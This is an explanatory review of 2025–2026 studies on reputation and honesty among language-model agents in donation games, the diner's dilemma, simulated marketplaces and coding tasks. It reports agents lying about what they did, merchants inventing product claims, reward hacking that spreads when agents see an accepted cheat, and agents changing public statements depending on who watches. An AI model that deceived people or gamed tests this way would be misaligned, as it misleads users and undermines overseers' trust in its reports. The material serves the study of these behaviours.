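Often only the agents involved see what happened, and others have to rely on their reports. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this with groups of nine agents running on the same model. In each encounter, a donor could pay 1 to give a recipient 5. The two never met again, so the recipient could not repay the donor. In some runs, the recipient could post a public message about the donor, with a tone it chose from a range between praise and harsh criticism.

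Donors become recipients in their next encounter. If others refuse to help anyone reported as selfish, a donor that keeps its 1 point can miss out on 5 points next time. Donating can therefore be an equilibrium if a point in the next round is worth at least 0.2 points now. The table shows how often donors gave, averaged over five runs. A point in the next round was worth 0.99 points now, except in the third column of figures, where it was worth 0.1.

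| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, next round worth 0.1 | Gossip, donors also report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 1% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 52% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 27% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 24% | 15% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 92% |
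| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 50% | 71% |

o4-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek did almost exactly what the theory predicts. GPT-4o Mini nearly always gave once there was gossip, even when it had no selfish reason to. The averages for Qwen and Gemini are imprecise, with standard errors above 20 percentage points.

When Zhu and colleagues told the agents that the game would end after 36 rounds, gossip no longer got most models to donate. GPT-4o Mini still donated 96% of the time and Llama 54%, but the other six donated at most 2% of the time. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* that models defected more often as a known last round approached.

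Gossip mattered here because it told agents about actions they had not seen. It was sometimes inaccurate. In one case, Gemini praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had given nothing, and in another, Qwen condemned a donor who had given. Replacing the messages with a 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents had been told which number was good.

In the last column, donors could also post a report about themselves. Under this condition, Qwen's donors never gave, and they reported this truthfully in only 36% of rounds. One wrote that it would defect and claim to have cooperated, although it expected the recipient to contradict it. These donors were trying to manage their reputations through reports instead of donations, but they all earned nothing because nobody donated.

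### Announcements, actions and trust ratings

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared what models planned, announced and did. Groups of five agents played six different games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action. Afterwards the agents saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. They saw their own ratings again when planning the next round.

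How often a model deviated from its announced action depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 deviated 96.7% of the time in one game and 15.3% in another, while Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 61.9% and Llama 4 Maverick from 10.2% to 98.6%. Where deviations were most common, the agent's private plan had already described them more than 90% of the time. The models wrote these plans on request, so the plans may not reveal how the models reached their decisions.

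The clearest results come from the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. Each gets 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one, but a diner always gains by ordering the expensive meal. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents, nearly all of them at first announced the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive meal. Their average trust rating rose from about 1.3 to 4, but they cooperated no more than before and still got 2 each.

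One Llama agent playing with four Claude agents had an average payoff of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. These payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap meal about half the time and helped pay for the others' expensive ones. The gap lasted for all ten rounds, although Llama saw every order and rated the others after each round. Shi and colleagues think Llama treated announcements as commitments and the other models did not. Llama did slightly worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

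Ordering a different meal from the one announced did not always hurt anyone. Llama agents grouped only with each other announced the expensive meal, ordered the cheap one and averaged 2.99.

Every group saw past actions and wrote ratings, so these experiments do not show the effect of either. Some groups became more honest over time. Claude agents playing the diner's dilemma with each other broke their word every time in the first round and 6% of the time in the second. But GPT agents broke theirs at least 90% of the time throughout, despite giving each other the lowest ratings.

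### Seller ratings based on noisy complaints

Online marketplaces often cannot check sellers' claims and have to rely on complaints, some of which are mistaken. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a market with 30 merchants run by language models, which wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80% of the claims the models added were unsupported, despite instructions to be honest.

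A platform that lowers a seller's rating after every complaint also punishes honest sellers. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore complaints up to a threshold slightly above the normal rate of mistakes. With r for the seller's current rating, from 0 to 1, and D for its complaint rate, the rating falls by

c × (1 + 3.6r) × max(0, D − 0.075),

where c sets the overall severity. A seller with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing. At 17.5%, a seller loses 0.10c if its rating is near 0 and 0.46c if its rating is near 1. Highly rated sellers lose more because the model assumes that buyers check their claims less carefully, so each false claim leads to fewer complaints.

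Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% without the threshold. The rule also gave the best overall result for buyers and honest sellers among the policies tested.

But the penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. They made fewer false claims only when they also received a short note after their rating fell, telling them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have hurt them. When the note stayed in their memory, unsupported claims fell to 20% for Llama 3.3 and 16% for Gemma 3. Without that memory, the merchants went back to making things up as soon as their ratings recovered.

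Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty because merchants that faced no penalty kept lying, but their comparison does not fully establish this. A generic note sent to some merchants at the same times had almost no effect, with or without a penalty. But no merchant received the reputation note while its rating held steady, so the note's wording alone might have made merchants more honest. The experiment also used simulated complaints and a fixed formula linking ratings to sales instead of the reactions of real buyers.

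### Cheating that spreads by example

In the experiments so far, agents had something to gain by impressing others. An agent's visible action can also change what others do when the agent is only trying to finish its own task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents from six commercial models. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task properly.

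The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. They were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In most experiments, they could open a file containing their teammates' code, often with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

Agents running on gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 4% cheated if the file contained only honest work, and 94% if it contained a cheat that the system had accepted. With one accepted cheat in the file, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

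The influence did not depend on anyone trying to exert it. In many of the experiments, the "teammate" was code that Vaid had saved from an earlier run. When the cheating teammate said nothing, 54 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 53 of 84 when it also recommended its method in the team chat.

In signalling models, observers learn about an agent from its actions, but here they seem to have learned mainly about the task. The code showed them a method that passed the faulty test, and the label was evidence that the system would allow it. Both affected how often agents cheated. In one experiment, 96% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, but only 68% did when also told that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

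Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

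Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings, which kept it at 12% in the networks instead of 30%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated when the warning came before the system had labelled the cheat, compared with 82% when it came after the system had accepted it.

### Reading others' records and protecting one's own

An agent can respond to other agents' reputations without caring about its own. *SODE* (2026), a framework for studying social behaviour in language models, measures these separately. It tests whether a model responds to its partner's reputation by varying the partner's reputation score. It tests whether the model cares about its own reputation by telling it either that its choice will go on a public record or that nobody will see it.

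Most of the experiments above let models see others' actions and also made their own actions visible. When Tewolde and colleagues introduced public records, for example, models could see their partners' past actions and knew that future partners would see theirs. The evidence that models respond to others' actions is strong, since they punished defectors and copied cheats. It is harder to tell whether they chose their own actions to influence what others thought of them.

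Nobody has a reputation yet in the first round of the gossip experiment, so agents can't respond to each other's records. The reasoning version of DeepSeek never donated without gossip and always donated with it, so its behavior already differed in that round. The most natural explanation is that it expected the recipient to report what it did, and its written reasoning includes this expectation. Prompts that discussed gossip and described the game's equilibria may have encouraged this reasoning, although DeepSeek still always donated when Zhu and colleagues left out the description of the equilibria.

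*CoopEval* gives weaker evidence. Models often wrote about influencing others when they played the same partner repeatedly or had a public record, and rarely when they had a mediator or contract. But the prompts in the first two cases told them that their actions "may influence" other players' decisions. Also, in the prisoner's dilemma with simple records, average payoffs fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9, whereas an agent protecting its reputation should cooperate more when it expects a longer game.

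Language models adapt what they say to their audience. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compares agents' public statements in a debate with off-the-record answers they gave in the same situation. Agents under social pressure often moved publicly towards the position of a participant who mattered to them, and often explained off the record how they had taken that relationship into account.
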